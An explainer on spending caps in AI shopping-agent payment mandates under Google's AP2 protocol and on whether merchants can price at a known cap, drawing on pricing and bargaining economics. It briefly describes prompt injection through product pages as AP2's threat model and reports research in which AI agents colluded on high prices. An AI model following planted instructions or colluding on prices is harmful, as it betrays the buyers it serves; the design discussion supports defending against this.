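# Spending caps in AI agent payment mandates and the prices merchants charge

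## How an AI agent is given permission to spend

An AI shopping agent is a program, built on a large language model, that searches for products, fills a basket and pays on a person's behalf. Before the agent can pay, the person signs a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what terms. The terms often include a spending cap, which is the most the agent may pay for a single purchase or in total. The cap protects the buyer if the agent makes a mistake or somebody tampers with it. Sellers would also like to know the cap when they set prices.

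A user who wants a pair of limited-edition shoes signs a mandate with a $200 limit, and the agent buys them for $199 while she does something else. This example is lightly adapted from the sample data in *Payment Mandate*, a documentation page for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. In the sample, the limit is 20,000 cents and the payment is 19,900.

The $199 price is one dollar below the $200 limit. The shop may charge everyone $199, and the user may have seen that price and rounded it up to set the limit. Or the shop may have known or worked out that the agent could spend up to $200, and set its price just below that. The payment record would look the same in both cases. The sample is a fictional shoe purchase from "Demo Merchant", written to illustrate a payment that passes its checks, so it isn't evidence that any shop has overcharged a customer.

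Google released AP2, an AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins, on September 16, 2025 (Weiss, 2025). On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to the alliance and that its Payments Technical Working Group would develop the protocol further (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

### Who does what in a purchase

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles. The wider manual, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, adds a sixth role, shared by the payment network and the card issuer.

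| Role | Task | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order, presents mandates | Which mandates fit the order |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains her signature | That the user is who she claims to be, and consents |
| Credential provider | Supplies the payment method, as a digital wallet does, and releases a payment token | The Payment Mandate, with every limit in it |
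| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the checkout, fulfils the order | The Checkout Mandate |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | That the token belongs to this checkout |
| Network and issuer | Carry the transaction and approve it | The Payment Mandate, where the network takes part |

The trusted surface is the only role in AP2 that a language model may not fill. It must be deterministic software, such as a screen in a banking app. AP2 requires this because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, for example on a product page. It therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. An agent may propose a purchase, but deterministic code checks it.

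One company can hold several of these roles, which affects who can read the cap. The firm that provides the agent may also run the trusted surface and the wallet, and a merchant may be its own payment processor.

### Two mandates, each open or closed

AP2 splits the user's permission into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent presents it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money, and the agent presents it to the credential provider, which may pass it on to the network and the merchant payment processor. A hash links the two mandates. It is a short string computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document.

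Either mandate can be open or closed, a distinction that AP2's *Agent Authorization* sets out. A closed mandate belongs to one finished transaction. An open mandate does not yet belong to any. It contains constraints that the eventual transaction must satisfy, together with the public key of the one agent that may use it. In the shoe example the four documents contain the following:

- The open Checkout Mandate allows one pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" from Demo Merchant. It has no price field.
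- The open Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to Demo Merchant, and includes the hash of the open Checkout Mandate.
- The closed Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout, with a total of $199 and 30-day returns.
- The closed Payment Mandate authorises $199, to Demo Merchant, from one particular card.

When the user is present, she needs only the closed pair. She sees the finished checkout and approves the exact price, much as in an ordinary online shop, so no cap is needed. Open mandates are for when the user is absent. Google added payments without the user present in version 0.2, which it released along with the donation, according to its *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

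The manual gives two typical instructions from an absent user, one to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100 and the other to buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 is a ceiling, and the user may well hope to pay far less. The $100 is the condition for buying, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will buy at $99.99 and has no reason to wait for $80. A mandate can record both numbers in the same field, as a maximum.

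### The purchase, step by step

AP2's *Flow Examples* walks through a purchase with the user absent. Applied to the shoes, it runs like this:

1. The user tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with her key. The hash inside the open Payment Mandate stops anyone from spending the $200 on an unrelated order. The agent's public key, which goes into both mandates, stops anyone but the agent from using them. The user now leaves.
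3. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant. The merchant returns a signed checkout for the shoes at $199.
4. The agent selects the open mandates that fit this checkout. It writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which verifies the signatures, tests the payment against each constraint and creates a payment token. It may share the mandate with the network and receive the token from there.
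6. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the closed mandate matches the checkout it signed and that the order meets the constraints in the open one, then initiates the payment.
7. The merchant payment processor verifies the Payment Mandates that arrive with the token, and the hashes that tie them to this checkout.
8. The processor signs a Payment Receipt for the agent, the credential provider and the network. The merchant signs a Checkout Receipt for the agent.

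The user commits to a $200 limit in the second step, before the merchant commits to a $199 price in the third, so a merchant that learned the limit in between could still change its price. In the sample data, the agent's closed Payment Mandate is timestamped only 13 seconds after the user's open one, which expires after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish its task, but that could be weeks for an instruction such as "when the price drops".

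If the merchant had asked for $201 and the agent had agreed, the credential provider would have found that 20,100 cents exceeded the limit of 20,000, returned an error receipt, and released no token. The agent must have received such a rejection before it presents an open mandate again, since otherwise it could spend the same $200 twice. A merchant or credential provider that cannot tell whether a purchase meets the constraints can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which may bring the user back to approve the finished checkout herself.

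The signature in the second step can come from the company behind the agent instead of from the user's own key. In this variant, which AP2 calls the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company signs after its trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. The user does not need a digital credential beforehand, but every merchant and wallet has to trust that the company asked her.

### Hiding parts of a signed record

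The agent has to show signed mandates to companies that do not need to read the whole of each one. It cannot delete the unneeded lines, because an ordinary digital signature covers the whole document and fails if anything in it changes. AP2 therefore uses a format called SD-JWT, which allows selective disclosure: the agent can withhold parts of a mandate without invalidating the signature. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines the format.

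Suppose the user allows two shops, Demo Merchant and a rival, but would prefer that neither learn about the other. For each shop, the software that prepares the mandate generates a random string, called a salt, and hashes it together with the shop's details. The signed mandate contains only the two hashes. The agent keeps each shop's salt and details separately, as a "disclosure". To buy from Demo Merchant, the agent sends it the signed mandate and Demo Merchant's disclosure. The merchant hashes the disclosure and finds the same hash in the mandate, which confirms that the user approved it as a seller. In AP2's sample, this hash begins "a5UMAdxC". The merchant can't learn the rival's name from the other hash. It can't even be sure that a rival exists, because the trusted surface may add decoy hashes that don't correspond to any shop.

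The salt prevents guessing. Without it, Demo Merchant could hash the details of every competitor it knew of and look for a match. Amounts of money would be even easier to guess, because there are only 20,001 whole-cent amounts from zero to $200, and a computer could hash them all in a moment.

Selective disclosure reveals a field completely or not at all. A credential provider cannot check a $199 purchase against a $200 limit if it has only a hash of the limit, so it needs to see the limit itself. AP2 marks allowed shops, acceptable items and payment instruments as fields the agent can disclose selectively, but it does not mark the amount limit this way. In the sample, the limit appears as a plain number inside the open Payment Mandate, where anyone who receives the mandate's contents can read it.

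### Two ways to write the limit

AP2 defines two constraints on amounts. The first, `payment.amount_range`, governs a single purchase. It has a currency, a maximum and, if the user wants one, a minimum. If *p* is the payment, *m* the minimum and *M* the maximum, the payment passes when

*m* ≤ *p* ≤ *M*

and the currencies match. For the shoes this is 0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000.

The other constraint, `payment.budget`, limits a running total, for an agent that uses the same mandate repeatedly. It works together with `payment.agent_recurrence`, which sets how often the agent may buy and, optionally, how many times. If *S* is the sum of the earlier payments and *B* the budget, a new payment *p* passes when

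*S* + *p* ≤ *B*.

Suppose a user allows one purchase a month, up to twelve times, with a total budget of $1,000, and the agent has spent $850. The next purchase can cost at most $150. If the mandate also limits each purchase to $200, the most the agent can spend is the lower of the per-purchase limit, *M*, and the remaining budget, *B* − *S*, which is still $150 here. A budget alone does little to limit any single purchase, because the first could use the entire $1,000 and still be allowed. It also requires someone to keep a running total, whereas a credential provider can check an amount range using only the two mandates it has been given.

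The documentation describes the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but the short example beside that description gives 100.50. The full sample follows the description, using 20000 for $200. Software that read 20000 as dollars would raise the user's limit from $200 to $20,000.

### What it means for the user to stay in control

One of AP2's principles is that the user must always be in control. That is too broad to test a design against, so it helps to divide user control into a hard limit on loss, predictable behaviour, understandable terms, and evidence for disputes.

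The signed cap is a hard limit on loss because no payment above it goes through, whatever the agent has read on a web page. In AP2, the credential provider enforces the cap in deterministic code. According to the security notes in the manual, a manipulated agent may still choose badly, and the constraints are there to limit the damage. For the shoes, the largest possible loss is $200, provided the credential provider enforces the cap correctly.

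The user should also be able to predict what the agent will do. If she signs for $200 and the shop offers the right shoes at $190, she should know in advance whether the agent can buy them, and the answer should not change from day to day for reasons she cannot see. She also has to understand the terms when the trusted surface shows them. "Up to $200" is easy to understand, but a formula that sets the limit might not be, even if it served her better.

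In a dispute, a third party such as a card network can use the signed mandates and receipts to establish what the user authorised and what each company received. Their hashes allow the adjudicator to link the order to the payment. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these records or how an adjudicator should rule on them.

The $199 purchase satisfies all four. It would still satisfy them if the shop had sold the same shoes to its previous customer for $150, because none of the four concerns the price a merchant charges below the cap.

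## When a spending cap the merchant knows becomes the price

A spending cap is the most an agent is allowed to pay, which may be far more than the agent would agree to pay. A merchant who knows the cap therefore can't always charge it, just as a shop that knows a customer has a $5,000 credit limit can't charge her $5,000 for a pair of shoes, because she would leave without buying them. Whether the cap becomes the price depends on how it relates to three other numbers.

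- The **spending cap**, *M*, is the limit in the signed mandate.
- The user's **willingness to pay**, *v*, is the highest price at which she would still rather have the item than the money. She rarely writes it down and may not know it exactly.
- The agent's **acceptance threshold**, *a*, is the highest price at which the agent would in fact buy. It depends on the agent's instructions and design, and it may lie well below the cap.
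- The **best rival price**, *r*, is what another seller would charge for the same item, including tax and delivery.

A purchase at price *p* leaves the user better off by *v* − *p*, or worse off if *p* is the larger number. An agent that served her perfectly would refuse to pay more than the cap, more than the item is worth to her, or more than a rival charges:

*a* = min(*M*, *v*, *r*)

A merchant that wants to charge an agent as much as possible needs to know *a*, the most the agent will pay. The cap is an upper bound on *a*, and equals *a* only when the agent is willing to spend right up to the cap.

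### Why users sign for more than they expect to pay

AP2's limit on a single purchase applies to the whole payment, so it has to cover everything on the bill. Suppose the user expects the shoes to cost $120. With 8% sales tax and $12 for delivery, the bill comes to $141.60, so a cap of $120 would block the purchase. Users can easily forget these extras. Google's Agentic checkout can buy an item once its price falls to a level the user chose, and Google warns on the help page that the tracked price leaves out shipping and tax.

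She may also be unsure what the shoes will cost by the time the agent finds them, and if she sets the cap too low, she misses the purchase. It is therefore sensible to round up to $200, which is $58.40 more than the bill she expects. The higher cap costs her nothing as long as the agent looks for a good price.

Other caps have no headroom because the user sets them at the target price, as in an instruction to buy shoes when the price falls below $100.

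Google's shopping tools blur the same distinction. In Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, the user enters the "amount you want to spend" and is notified when the price falls "within your budget", although most people want to spend less than their budget. With Agentic checkout, the user still reviews the purchase and taps a button, so she can decline. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for AP2. The user names the products and the amount the agent can spend, and the agent buys when it finds a match.

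### How $80 changes hands

Suppose the shoes cost the merchant $60 and it usually sells them for $120. The user has signed a cap of $200, and the shoes are worth $150 to her. This example ignores tax and delivery.

If the merchant knows the cap and knows that her agent accepts any offer within it, the merchant charges $200, and the payment still passes every check in the protocol. The merchant's margin rises from $60 to $140, and the user pays the extra $80. Buying the shoes leaves her $50 worse off, whereas at the ordinary price she would have been $30 better off.

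If the agent also checks a rival shop that sells the same shoes for $130, the merchant can't charge much more than that, though it might get a dollar or two extra for faster delivery. The comparison saves the user most of the overcharge, but she still pays $10 more than the merchant's ordinary customers.

| What the agent refuses to pay | Highest price | Merchant's margin | User's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
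| More than the $200 cap | $200 | $140 | −$50 |
| More than the $150 the shoes are worth to her | $150 | $90 | $0 |
| More than a rival's $130 | $130 | $70 | +$20 |
| More than the merchant's ordinary $120 | $120 | $60 | +$30 |

The cap is $200 in all four rows. The agent's way of deciding accounts for the whole difference in price.

### Taking the first offer that is good enough

An agent that buys at any price within the cap is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Herbert Simon proposed such rules in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as a more realistic account of human decisions than the economist's assumption that people compare every option and choose the best. In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price and anything above it satisfactory.

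Simon considered the obvious objection that a rational seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. He replied that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller then needs an acceptance price. Simon worked out that, on any given day, this price should equal what the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on.

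The same method works for a buyer. Suppose an agent can visit three shops in turn but cannot go back, and each shop's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. Suppose also that the user would pay $200 if she had to. The agent works backwards:

1. At the third shop it has no alternatives left, so it accepts any price. On average it would pay $150.
2. At the second shop it should therefore refuse anything above $150. If it gets this far, it can expect to pay $137.50.
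3. At the first shop it should refuse anything above $137.50.

An agent that follows this plan pays about $130 on average. An agent that accepts any price up to its $200 cap buys at the first shop and pays $150 on average, about $20 more.

That loss is modest because the shops in this calculation do not react to the agent. Simon's house buyers also make offers that do not depend on the seller's acceptance price. A buyer who knew that the seller would take $15,000 would have no reason to offer $25,000. Likewise, a merchant that knows an agent will accept $200 has no reason to quote $150, so the average price rises from $150 to $200.

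Simon suggested that people also adjust their thresholds, expecting more when satisfactory options are easy to find and settling for less when they are hard to find. A signed cap is fixed, but an agent can keep a separate threshold below it and lower that threshold as it learns what shops charge. The cap then matters only if something goes wrong. If the agent uses the cap as its only decision rule, it cannot tell a good price from the worst price the user would tolerate.

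### A budget is different from a valuation

Economists who study buyers with limited money distinguish a buyer's budget from the buyer's valuation, or willingness to pay. Che and Gale (2000) use two examples to explain why in *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer*. In both, the good costs the seller nothing, and the most the buyer could be persuaded to pay is between 0 and 1.

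In one example, the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller knows that the budget is 2. The seller's best price is ½, the same as if the budget were unlimited. The buyer would refuse a price of 2.

In the other example, the buyer values the good at 2 and has a budget somewhere between 0 and 1. The best single price would bring in ¼ on average. The seller can double that by selling chances of getting the good, at a price of 2*x* for a probability *x*. A buyer with a budget of 0.6 spends all of it on a 30% chance, because the good is worth more to the buyer than the whole budget.

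Che and Gale also prove that a seller who knows the budget should name a single price. If *p*\* is the price that would be most profitable with no budget limit, and *w* is the budget, the best price is

min(*p*\*, *w*).

This is a serious objection to the idea that a known cap becomes the price. Suppose the valuations of the shoe shop's customers are spread evenly between $60 and $180. The merchant's expected profit per shopper at price *p* is

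(*p* − 60) × (180 − *p*) / 120,

which is highest at $120. This explains the ordinary price. If the merchant learns that a user has a $200 cap, its best price is still $120, because at $200 none of these customers would buy. If it learns that her cap is $90, its best price is $90.

A satisficing agent removes the protection. It will buy at the $200 cap whether the shoes are worth $70 or $170 to the user, so the merchant can treat the cap as if it were her valuation. The merchant's expected profit rises from $30 per shopper, when the price is $120 and only half of them buy, to a guaranteed $140.

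Even an agent that refuses bad deals may pay somewhat more because of a known cap. People who sign high caps may also tend to value the item highly, so the cap may be evidence of what they are willing to pay. Che and Gale show that when high budgets and high valuations go together, the most profitable price is at least as high for a buyer with a larger budget as for one with a smaller budget. The merchant might then quote $135 to a user with a $200 cap, but it would lose the sale if the shoes were worth only $130 to her.

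### The argument in four premises

The price reaches the cap if all of the following are true:

1. The merchant learns the cap before it commits to a price.
2. The agent buys at any price within the cap.
3. The merchant can set a price for this buyer alone.
4. Neither a rival offer nor further search by the agent holds the price down.

### Learning the cap in time

In the current version of AP2, the cap is in the Payment Mandate, which the agent has no reason to send to the merchant. A merchant that processes its own payments would see the cap, but only after signing the checkout and committing to a price. It could then use the cap for the next order, or decline the payment and quote again.

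Merchants can also learn the cap in other ways. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* describes an early version of the protocol in which the merchant received the user's signed instruction, including a description of her goal in ordinary language. If the goal was to buy below $100, the merchant could see that number. An agent may also reveal the budget while talking to a seller. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) calls it "preference leakage" when a buyer's private valuation reaches the seller without either side deliberately disclosing it. Even without being told anything, a merchant can estimate the cap by making a series of offers and seeing which ones the agent refuses.

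Che and Gale offer another reason for doubt. Some sellers, such as those of real estate, ask buyers to prove what they can afford. Che and Gale find that this gains the seller nothing when buyers with larger budgets also tend to value the item more, because a buyer with a large budget can show a small one. A user can do something similar by signing a lower cap, at the risk of missing the purchase. But once she has signed, her agent carries only that cap and can't show the merchant a lower one.

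### Buying at any price within the cap

A user can tell her agent to find the lowest price, and a capable agent may do it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Automated but Risky Game* by having nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also had a budget, which ranged from 20% below the estimated wholesale cost to 20% above retail. The buyer's instructions were to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

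Buyers with generous budgets bargained less. When the budget was at or above the retail price, they tended to accept the first offer within it. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels. Some of this difference arises because any deal within a budget below retail has to be at a discount.

Some buyers given a budget 20% above the retail price paid more than retail. In conversations the researchers read, this often began when the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, the seller moved its offer towards that figure, and the buyer agreed. Only the four weaker models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models, paid above retail. The five stronger ones, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, never did, and today's models are more capable than any of the nine.

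The premise looks false in its extreme form for a capable agent that knows what an item normally costs, since it would recognise $200 as a bad price for $120 shoes. But the experiment gave every buyer the retail price. An agent shopping for something unusual may have no comparable figure and may fall back on the cap. Capability also doesn't help much if the user tells the agent to buy as soon as the price drops below $100, because an agent that buys at $99 has done what she asked.

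### Setting a price for one buyer

A shop that posts one price for everybody cannot charge one user $200 and the next $120. It may have good reasons to keep a single price, since customers compare what they paid and the law may restrict personalised pricing, but AP2 does not require it to. The merchant signs a separate checkout for each order, and the protocol lets the merchant and the shopping system it uses decide what the checkout contains. The credential provider compares the payment with the user's cap and never sees what other customers paid.

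A single price also protects people less as satisficing agents become more common. Suppose one merchant faces 100 shoppers whose valuations are spread evenly between $60 and $180, with no other sellers. If they all judge the price against their own valuation, the merchant does best by charging $120, selling 50 pairs and earning $3,000.

Suppose 20 of the shoppers switch to agents that accept any price up to $200. The merchant's best price is now $135, at which it sells to all 20 agents and 30 of the other shoppers and earns $3,750. If 40 shoppers use such agents, the best price is $200. The merchant then sells only to the agents and earns $5,600, compared with at most $5,000 at a price low enough to attract any other shoppers. It needs to know only that $200 is a typical cap, not what each shopper's cap is. The other shoppers who still buy pay $15 more in the first case, and none of them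 buy in the second.

A shop can also charge people different amounts by lowering one public price over time. Che and Gale show that a seller facing buyers who may have limited budgets can gain by committing to a schedule of falling prices. In their example, keen buyers pay 4 immediately and the rest wait until the price falls to 2. Agents with fixed targets would make such a schedule more profitable. If three users have told their agents to buy at $110, $100 and $90, a slow markdown sells to each user at her target. A person might wait for a lower price, but these agents have instructions to buy when the price reaches the target.

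### Many sellers without competition

Agents' ability to compare shops is probably the best reason to expect that caps will not become prices. If another shop sells the shoes for $130, an agent that looks there won't pay $200. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may search more easily than people or know more about the products on offer, and that either could intensify competition. According to *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), agents can not only browse more easily but also make new kinds of enquiry about a product before buying.

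Prices can still rise when there are many sellers. Diamond (1971), in *A Model of Price Adjustment*, described a market with many identical shops in which a buyer learns a shop's price only by going there, and each visit takes time. Suppose every shop charges $70, and a buyer would pay $2 to avoid the time and trouble of visiting another one. If one shop raises its price to $71, a buyer who is already inside will pay it, because going elsewhere would save only $1. Every shop can therefore raise its price to $71, and once buyers expect that price, the shops can raise it again.

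A shop that cut its price would attract no extra visitors, because nobody can see the price before visiting. Prices therefore rise to the monopoly price, which maximises the shops' combined profit. For the shoes, with valuations spread as before, that price is $120.

More shops would not lower the price. A new shop would take a share of the visitors and face the same choice as the others, so more sellers would split the profits. Cheaper search wouldn't necessarily lower the price either. If visiting another shop cost two cents, the price would rise in smaller steps but reach the same level.

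If the buyers are satisficing agents with $200 caps, the price keeps rising past $120, because they will buy at any price up to $200. This would be true even if search were free, because an agent that buys at the first shop within its cap never learns what the second one charges.

Diamond acknowledged how much his result depends on its assumptions. In his model, each shop receives a fixed share of customers, whatever it has charged in the past. If a reputation for low prices attracted more customers, he expected the price to settle below the monopoly level but above the competitive one. In Adam's *Competitive Prices in Markets with Search and Information Frictions*, buyers know the distribution of prices in two or more groups of shops and can choose which group to search. Competitive pricing is then the only equilibrium, even with search costs. Adam also found that the level of search costs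 strongly affects whether prices converge to that equilibrium, so lower search costs can help once buyers have some idea of where to look.

Two agents with the same language model and the same $200 mandate could be in different positions, depending on how they search. An agent that consults a price-comparison list before choosing a shop is in a similar position to Adam's buyers, while one that opens shops one by one and stops at the first price within its cap is at least as badly off as Diamond's buyers.

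Comparing products also has limits. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models three firms whose products differ in quality, with an agent that chooses the best combination of quality and price from everything on sale. All three firms make sales, with the better products going to buyers willing to pay more, and the cap plays no part in setting the prices. But if only one shop has the limited-edition shoes, the agent may find no close substitute. A rival's price may also be inflated. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites research in which independent AI agents colluded on high prices in repeated price-setting games.

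### Raising the bill while the list price stays the same

A merchant whose public price is fixed at $120 can still use the remaining $80 under a $200 cap in several ways.

The merchant can sell a more expensive variant. If the mandate allows "running shoes, up to $200", the merchant can show the agent a $190 pair first, and an agent that accepts the first suitable option will take it. A mandate that names one exact model, as AP2's sample does, prevents this. Che and Gale's theory helps explain why a merchant might stock such variants even if it can't see anyone's cap. A seller that doesn't know buyers' budgets can often earn more from a menu of qualities or quantities than from one version at one price. Devanur and Weinberg (2017), in *The optimal mechanism for selling to a budget-constrained buyer*, found that with *k* possible budgets the ideal menu could contain up to 3 × 2^(*k*−1) − 1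 options, which is 11 for three budgets.

The merchant can also add items to the order, such as a cleaning kit or damage insurance, and the credential provider will approve the payment if the total stays within the cap. Under AP2, the merchant checks the items in an order against the user's Checkout Mandate, so the company that profits from an extra item is also responsible for rejecting it. The user would have the signed mandate as evidence in a dispute, but she would first have to notice the extra charge.

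Delivery charges work in a similar way. An agent that compares only item prices would prefer $120 shoes with $40 delivery to $130 shoes with free delivery, and the user would pay $30 more than she had to. As a safeguard, Google's Agentic checkout shows the user an estimated total that includes shipping and tax, and it is designed to buy only if the final price is no higher than the total she confirmed.

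Finally, the merchant can withhold discounts. It could list the shoes at $200 and give a 40% discount code to anyone who signs up for its newsletter. Most customers would pay $120, and an agent that never looked for a code would pay $200. According to Google's help page, Agentic checkout does not currently support promo codes or loyalty rewards. Google's Universal Cart, announced in 2026, does use loyalty information and merchant offers to help a user choose how to pay. Comparing list prices would not reveal the problem, because the list price is the same for everybody.

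## When showing the cap helps the buyer

A spending cap can also lower the price. Suppose a tent is worth $250 to a user and costs the merchant $80, and the merchant would normally charge $160. If the merchant believes that the user's agent cannot pay more than $120, it can sell at $120 and earn $40, or hold out for $160 and earn nothing. It therefore sells at $120, and the user saves $40.

Showing the cap helps the buyer only if the cap is lower than the price the merchant would otherwise ask. If she had signed a mandate with a $200 cap, to leave room for tax and delivery, showing it would not have lowered the $160 price.

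### The advantage of being unable to pay more

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked how a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house could convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to take the buyer's word for it. Schelling's solution was for the buyer to sign an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 including the forfeit, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

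Another of Schelling's examples resembles a payment mandate. A board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this has no reason to ask the agent for $17,000.

The seller can use the same tactic. If he commits to $19,000 first, the buyer must either pay that or go without. If each commits without knowing that the other has, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one. A large shop can commit easily because it can argue that a discount for one customer would mean a discount for everybody. A low cap therefore works best on a merchant that already sets a separate price for each customer, though such a merchant can also charge a careless agent its full cap.

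The user may also set the cap too low, because she rarely knows what the tent costs the merchant. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $140, and the merchant would ask $160 in any case. The merchant will accept her cap only if it covers the cost.

| Cap she shows | Chance of a sale | Her gain if she buys | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $90 | $90 |
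| $140 | 100% | $110 | $110 |
| $120 | 75% | $130 | $97.50 |
| $100 | 50% | $150 | $75 |

The best cap here is $140. At $100 she is worse off on average than if she had not tried to bargain.

### A limit the merchant cannot see

Suppose the user signs the $120 cap but the merchant doesn't know about it. The merchant asks its usual $160, the agent cannot pay, and the user misses a purchase that would have left her $90 better off. To avoid this, she would sign for at least $160. The merchant can work that out, so it keeps charging $160. The agent could tell the merchant that its limit is $120, but an agent with a $200 limit could make the same claim.

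Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract between an agent and the person it acts for cannot work as a commitment if outsiders cannot observe the contract. This holds when the agent and that person have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job. Katz also showed that the conclusion depends on these conditions.

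### Whether an AP2 cap can commit the user

An AP2 cap binds the agent, but the merchant does not normally see it before quoting a price. To use the cap as a commitment, the agent would have to show the merchant the signed Payment Mandate before asking for a quote. AP2's example flows do not include this step.

A merchant that saw the cap might still doubt that it was final. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the third party behind the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. In AP2, the merchant only has to reach the user, which it can do by returning an "unresolved constraint" error. She would then see a finished checkout for the tent at $160. Since the tent is worth $250 to her, she would probably approve it, and a merchant that expects this has no reason to lower the price to $120.

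A price above the cap is not a valid reason for this error, but a merchant could return the error for a vague reason, such as doubt about whether the colour matches the order. The merchant could also quote $160 and wait for the user to sign a mandate with a higher cap.

Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied publicly announced contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret. They found that an announcement can still have some value as a commitment, depending on how the agents' actions affect one another and the people they represent. Both sides act through agents in their game, so it is an imperfect guide to what a shop will quote. But it suggests that the chance of a second, higher mandate weakens a cap without necessarily making it worthless.

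The cap is more convincing if nobody can reach the user in time to raise it. Schelling observed that a messenger's offer is firm when the sender is too far away to change it before the bargaining ends. A user on a long flight while the last tent is on sale is in much the same position. A wallet could imitate this by blocking increases to an item's limit for a day, but a user who had misjudged the price would then lose the tent.

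The company behind the agent may be able to commit more credibly than its users can. In Schelling's example, an insurance company's threat to sue over an accident is more believable than the driver's own, because the insurer has a reputation to maintain for later claims. A shopping service with millions of users could similarly adopt a rule that it never asks a user for more money once a merchant has seen her cap. It would have a reason to keep the rule, because if it gave way once, merchants would expect it to do so again.

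### Revealing part of the truth

A buyer may also get a lower price by revealing something about how much she values the item, without committing to anything. Suppose 100 people are considering a pair of shoes that costs the merchant $60. Half of them value the shoes at $100 and half at $200, but the merchant can't tell which are which. It charges $200 because selling to half of them at that price earns $7,000, while selling to everybody at $100 would earn $4,000. If all 100 people revealed their exact valuations, the merchant would charge each of them that amount, and nobody would gain by buying.

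Now suppose the merchant learns only which of two groups a shopper belongs to. The first group contains all 50 low-value shoppers and 19 of the high-value ones. The merchant earns $2,760 from this group at a price of $100 and $2,660 at $200, so it charges $100. The 31 high-value shoppers in the second group still pay $200. The low-value shoppers can buy at half the earlier price, but they only break even. The 19 high-value shoppers in the first group save $100 each. The merchant earns $7,100 in total, slightly more than before.

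Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) showed in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* that, with the right groups, a monopolist earns no more than it would from a single price, and buyers receive all the remaining gains from trade. In one example, production is free and valuations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are equally common. The seller's most profitable single price is 3, which leaves buyers with an average gain of 0.6. The best grouping for buyers doubles this to 1.2, while the seller's profit stays at 1.8.

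However, buyers aren't guaranteed this gain. Some groupings leave the seller indifferent between several prices, and Bergemann and colleagues show that buyers in the same groups can get either the largest possible gain or none, depending on which price the seller picks. Buyers would also have trouble forming the groups themselves. In the shoe example, the 31 people who pay $200 would rather be in the cheaper group. If they could join it by claiming to have a low valuation, everybody would be in it, and the price would return to $200. Somebody who knows the valuations, such as an internet company with a lot of data, would have to assign the shoppers to groups. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that buyers would have a reason to mislead even an intermediary that was trying to help them.

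### Proving a maximum

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) models buyers who choose what to reveal but can reveal only true information that the seller can verify.

If a buyer can only reveal her exact valuation or stay silent, disclosure never helps her against a monopolist, because the seller charges her the full valuation she reveals. A buyer whose valuation is above the price for silent buyers therefore stays silent, so the seller has no reason to charge silent buyers less than its usual price, and it may charge them much more. In one possible outcome, the seller assumes that any silent buyer has the highest possible valuation, so all buyers reveal their valuations and gain nothing.

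Buyers can do better if they can prove that their valuation lies in a range. Take the earlier shoe shop, whose customers have valuations spread evenly between $60 and $180. The shoes cost it $60, and its ordinary price is $120. Applied to this shop, the method of Ali and colleagues gives the following prices:

- A shopper who proves nothing pays $120, as before.
- A shopper who proves that the shoes are worth no more than $120 to her pays $90.
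- A shopper who proves that they are worth no more than $90 to her pays $75, and the prices continue downwards in the same way.

The merchant charges $90 to someone who has proved a maximum of $120 because it can infer that the shoes are worth between $90 and $120 to her. If they were worth $90 or less, she would have proved that instead. The merchant cannot earn more from this group by raising the price, because it would lose too many sales. Nobody pays more than before, and people who could not afford the ordinary price can now buy. The average gain per shopper rises from $15 to $20, and the merchant's profit per shopper rises from $30 to $40.

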